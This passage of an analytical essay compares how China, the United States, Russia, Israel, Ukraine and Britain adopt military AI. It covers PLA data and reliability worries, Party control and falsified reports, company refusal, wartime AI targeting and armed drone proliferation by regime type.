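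Chinese writers worried a good deal about data. China has not fought a war for more than four decades, so its army has no recent combat records to train models on. Exercises are a poor substitute because they lack the scale and intensity of battle. Writers from a naval academy in Dalian added that the armed forces keep some data on paper and seldom digitise it, and others complained that different parts of the military struggle to share data. Maven's algorithms had a similar data problem in Ukraine until the Americans gathered pictures from the war itself.

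The writers also thought that the army's technical standards and testing were too weak. Many distrusted the software because nobody can fully explain how a neural network reaches its answer and an enemy can fool it with doctored inputs. They feared it might attack friendly forces, kill civilians or cause unintended escalation. They criticised Chinese sensors as well. Most believed the United States was ahead, and a group at Tsinghua University called China's military AI "still in its infancy", which Bresnick thinks was probably an overstatement.

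These articles predate most of the purchases that CSET later counted, and the army may have solved some of the problems since. Bresnick does not claim that commanders listen to the writers. But the writers' worries closely resemble those that officers and officials in the United States describe, even though no campaign in China prompted them, so doubt about whether a machine will work seems to arise from the job itself.

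Party control creates a further obstacle, which Chinese writers can discuss only in part. Lim (2026), in *China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, searched more than 145,000 articles in the army's official newspaper from 2018 to mid-2026. Articles insisting on a human commander's final authority over AI rose from 45 in 2018 to 153 in 2025, faster than the newspaper's coverage of AI as a whole. The Chinese army makes much the same promise about human control as the Pentagon, without a Stop Killer Robots campaign at home. Commanders everywhere have their own reasons to keep final authority, which makes it harder to credit Western campaigners with the Pentagon's promise.

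Xi Jinping has removed many of those commanders. By January 2026, five of the six men he had appointed in 2022 to the Central Military Commission, which runs the armed forces, were gone. Lim argues that frightened officers report what their superiors want to hear, and that any AI trained on their reports will learn the falsehoods too. The leadership's disciplinary rules of late 2025 warned against "fabricated training results", so it knows about the false reports. Yet Lim found no article that connected false reporting under political pressure with the data that military AI depends on.

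This argument applies to software that advises commanders on the basis of readiness reports and supply records. It applies much less to software that analyses radar or satellite images, as Lim accepts. It is also an inference, since no outside observer has seen a system fail for this reason. However, Probasco and colleagues think the PLA wants decision-support software partly because its leaders doubt their officers' judgement. The Party's control of the army may therefore speed up AI purchases while making some of the systems less reliable.

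### Whether Chinese companies and engineers can refuse

Chinese law compels companies to cooperate with state security bodies on request, according to the Belfer Center. A Chinese company in Anthropic's position would have little hope of winning a lawsuit against the defence ministry. But the state may rarely need to compel companies. McFaul and colleagues counted 3,789 organisations that bid for at least one AI contract in two years, of which 1,560 won at least one. Even a small award can lead to contracts that are closed to outsiders and pay better than civilian sales. Registered military suppliers also get subsidies and prestige.

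Procurement records don't show which companies chose not to bid, so a company that dislikes military work can stay away unnoticed. Staying away is harder if the army wants that company's product in particular, and refusing hardly matters for the most popular models. DeepSeek publishes its models for anyone to run, so a contractor can install one on a military network without asking the company. An October 2025 Reuters report in BusinessWorld found signs of DeepSeek's models in a dozen PLA tenders. DeepSeek did not answer questions about military use.

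An engineer in China may be able to change jobs quietly, but a public petition like the one at Google would be far riskier. Bresnick assumes that even technical criticism of the army can damage a career there, so he counted recommendations for improvement as veiled admissions of weakness. Moral objections might be disguised in the same way, since a researcher who thinks a targeting system is immoral would be safer calling it unreliable.

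The absence of protest therefore does not show that China's army faces no constraint. Chinese respondents to the nine-country survey also agreed, on average, that machines should not decide alone about life and death. More importantly, officers and institutes that doubt a tool can leave it unused, which would be a constraint through elite opinion even if no outsider learned of it. Poor data and false reports can delay a programme by as long as any campaign against it, but they are not constraints of opinion because they do harm even when nobody opposes the programme.

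The PLA also excludes new companies from many contracts by requiring bidders to have at least three years' experience. There must be exceptions, since the PLA asks for models from DeepSeek, which was founded in 2023. The Pentagon has an office for bringing in start-ups, but the Pentagon's complicated procurement rules kept most leading AI companies away in 2018. In both countries, procurement rules may well have kept out more talent than ethical objections have.

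### Democracies at war

Israel and Ukraine show that elected governments can adopt AI for targeting quickly when they are at war. Israel's army uses two systems, Gospel and Lavender, that draw on satellite images, intercepted communications and drone footage. According to press reports, Gospel recommends buildings to strike and Lavender marks people. Because the army runs these systems itself, no supplier could withdraw them, and staff protests at Microsoft, Google and Amazon could at most affect the storage and translation services around them.

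Being a democracy also did not determine how carefully Israel used AI targeting systems. T.wai, an Italian research institute, compared Israeli targeting with Project Maven. Official statements and the available reporting described the Americans as following procedures, while investigative journalists alleged that Israel had prioritised speed, scrutinised targets less and accepted more errors. The real difference may be smaller, because governments usually describe their own conduct more favourably than investigators do, and at least one American officer also accepted Maven's findings almost automatically.

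Ukraine relied on foreign companies to adopt military AI. According to the Belfer Center, its forces used Palantir's MetaConstellation software to combine commercial satellite images with secret intelligence, which helped them strike Russian positions during the liberation of Kherson. They entered the city in November 2022, less than nine months after the invasion began. Palantir was willing to help, and Ukraine's own engineers were unlikely to refuse such work while their country was fighting for its survival.

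Ukrainian units also fly drones with guidance software. The pilot chooses a target on a screen, and the software tracks it and steers the final stretch, so jamming the radio link no longer protects the target. Under the Pentagon's definitions, such a drone would count as semi-autonomous because a person selected the target. The software has obvious appeal in a war where drone operations account for an estimated 70 to 80 per cent of casualties, according to *AI Policies for Defense and Security* (Grantland, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026), a student study for the UN's disarmament research institute.

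Grantland and colleagues report that Russian officials have admitted to being one and a half to two years behind Ukraine, even though Russia is fighting the same war with similar cheap drones and its government has suppressed domestic opposition far more thoroughly than Ukraine's. Russia has concentrated on software for single tasks. Glaz turns drone video into map coordinates, and Groza calculates ranges for artillery. Neither task strictly requires AI, so the table may overstate Russia's progress. By 2025 Russia was collecting video, flight data and strike results on a large scale to improve its methods.

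Comparing Ukraine with Russia does not isolate the effect of their systems of government, because Ukraine had American intelligence and Western software and Russia had neither. Russian industry had also struggled with unmanned aircraft long before the war. Lawfare's *Preventing the Proliferation of Armed Drones* recounts that a prototype armed drone, the Stork, crashed and burned on take-off in January 2010. The comparison does show that a government free of protest can still fall behind a democratic neighbour with better suppliers.

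### Regime type and armed drones

Political scientists have studied the adoption of armed drones statistically, but no one has yet published a comparable study of military AI. Drones are a reasonable stand-in because they provoked similar objections and many countries wanted them. They differ from AI in that a pilot flies them and a country can buy them ready-made.

In *Droning On*, Fuhrmann and Horowitz (2017) assembled the first systematic data on which countries sought and obtained drones. Countries with territorial disputes or a terrorism problem were more likely to want them, and a country's technical capacity strongly predicted whether it would get the most advanced kinds. Democracies and autocracies were both more likely to develop armed drones than mixed regimes, which combine features of the two. Fuhrmann and Horowitz suggest that elected leaders may value drones because they spare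 soldiers, while dictators may value them because they can also be used against their own people. China used surveillance drones to watch protests in Xinjiang in 2014, according to Penn Today's *Penn Researcher Illustrates Impact of Drone Usage in Areas of Conflict*.

*Who's prone to drone?* (Horowitz, Schwartz and Fuhrmann, 2022) tracked countries annually from 1994 to 2019 to identify which national characteristics were associated with pursuing armed drones and which with obtaining them. From 1994 to 2010, the type of government made no significant difference. From 2011 to 2019, non-democracies were significantly more likely both to pursue and to obtain armed drones. Countries seeking international status were also more likely to pursue them.

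The same three researchers gave the supporting figures in a November 2020 article, reprinted by Al Majalla as *China Has Made Drone Warfare Global*. Before 2011, only the United States, Britain and Israel had armed drones. Another 18 countries acquired them by the end of 2019, 11 of which bought from China. Nine of those 11 were not democracies when they first got the drones. Overall, non-democracies were more than eight times as likely as democracies to acquire armed drones from 2011 to 2019.

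The researchers attribute the change to China's arrival as an exporter. The United States had belonged since 1987 to the Missile Technology Control Regime, a voluntary agreement to limit the spread of missiles that could carry weapons of mass destruction. It restricted sales of unmanned craft able to carry more than 500 kilograms further than 300 kilometres, including the best American drones. A 2015 American policy also required buyers to respect international law and not to use drones for unlawful surveillance or force against their own people. China had not joined the agreement, claimed that its models fell just below the limits, and asked buyers few questions. Between 2011 and 2019, the United States sold armed drones only to France.

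On this account, autocracies overtook democracies because they had a willing seller, and domestic protest played no part. The sales figures fit, since half of all new owners were non-democracies that bought from China. The result for 1994 to 2010 is weaker support than it seems, however, because only three countries had armed drones by 2010, and a study with so few cases would struggle to detect an effect of regime type even if there was one. Opposition to drones in democracies also grew after 2010, at the same time as Chinese exports. Germany twice decided against arming its drones with missiles in those years, more because of party politics than any shortage of sellers.

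American export rules were also a kind of democratic restraint, but on other countries' armed forces. In July 2020 the Trump administration reinterpreted the 1987 Missile Technology Control Regime so that slower drones, including the Reaper, no longer fell into its strictest category. It soon notified Congress of sales to Taiwan, a democracy, and the United Arab Emirates, which is not one. If supply was the main reason for the gap between democracies and autocracies, sales like these should narrow it.

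Other counts give reasons not to read too much into ownership. Penn Global's *Combat Drones Made in China Are Coming to a Conflict Near You* cites Stockholm International Peace Research Institute figures showing that China delivered 220 drones to 16 countries in about a decade, an average of about 14 each. A country may use a dozen drones for a parade or for a military campaign. Democracies are the majority of owners when researchers count all larger drones, armed or not. Sauer and Schornig (2012), in *Killer Drones*, found that two-thirds of the 34 countries listed in 2011 as holding medium or heavy models were democracies.

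Military AI could follow the same path if a supplier exports it as freely. NATO bought its version of the Maven Smart System from Palantir, so finished targeting software already crosses borders. Autocracies that cannot build their own could buy it from China in future, and would then appear as fast adopters in a count of owners, whatever their citizens or engineers thought.

### Threat, money, industry or government

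Differences in adoption among the six countries have at least four possible explanations, and the table below shows how they coincide.

| Country | Government | Threat | Money | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Democracy | Rivalry with China, wars abroad | Largest defence budget | Leading AI companies |
| China | Autocracy | Rivalry with the United States, no recent war | Second-largest budget | Strong AI companies, short of the best chips |
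| Russia | Autocracy | At war since 2022 | Large war spending | Weak in drones and AI |
| Israel | Democracy | War from October 2023 | Modest, with American aid | Strong technology sector |
| Ukraine | Democracy | Invaded in 2022 | Dependent on allies | Many drone makers, allied software |
| United Kingdom | Democracy | No war at home | Mid-sized budget | Smaller than America's |

Threat explains the most about combat use of military AI, because an army at peace has no combat to use it in. China has no record of using AI in battle because it has not been fighting, so that absence doesn't show how fast it adopts the technology. War also pushed Ukraine and Israel to use software that a peacetime army might have tested for years. But threat cannot explain why Russia trailed Ukraine, or why the United States had targeting algorithms in the field before Russia or Ukraine was fighting on today's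 scale.

Money helps explain the American lead. Few countries can afford to keep funding a programme that, like Maven, disappoints its users for years. *Politics doesn't determine whether a government uses advanced AI surveillance*, a news item on a Carnegie Endowment study, gives some outside support. The study found that a country's use of AI surveillance was more closely related to its defence spending than to its type of government, and that liberal democracies used it at the highest rate. Surveillance is mostly police work, though, so the finding applies only loosely to armies.

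Industry probably matters most in determining who can build AI at all. China has capable companies, but its best models have depended partly on American chips, whose export Washington restricts. PLA units have kept requesting them anyway. McFaul and Bresnick found that a military laboratory requested 16 export-controlled Nvidia H100 processors in May 2025. Bresnick adds in *China Bets Big on Military AI* that the army may lack skilled staff, and that its centralised decision-making may limit what it gains from decision-support software. That centralisation does come from the form of government, and it slows adoption.

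Six countries are too few to weigh the four explanations against each other. Only two are autocracies, and one of those is at war with a neighbour that has richer backers. The United States and China would be the best pair to compare because they have similar wealth and industry but different systems of government. However, the date on which Chinese troops first received AI for finding targets is unknown. Comparing Israel and Britain could show how war affects adoption in democracies, but the British dates are missing.

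Even a few cases can show that autocracies do not always adopt first. Russia did not beat Ukraine, and there is no evidence that China is ahead of the United States. The weaker claim that an autocracy saves time on programmes that protest would have delayed in a democracy could still be true, but comparing dates between countries cannot test it. Even if the United States reached every milestone first, Google's petitioners or Anthropic's two limits may have delayed it on some of them, and only the history of each programme can show by how much.
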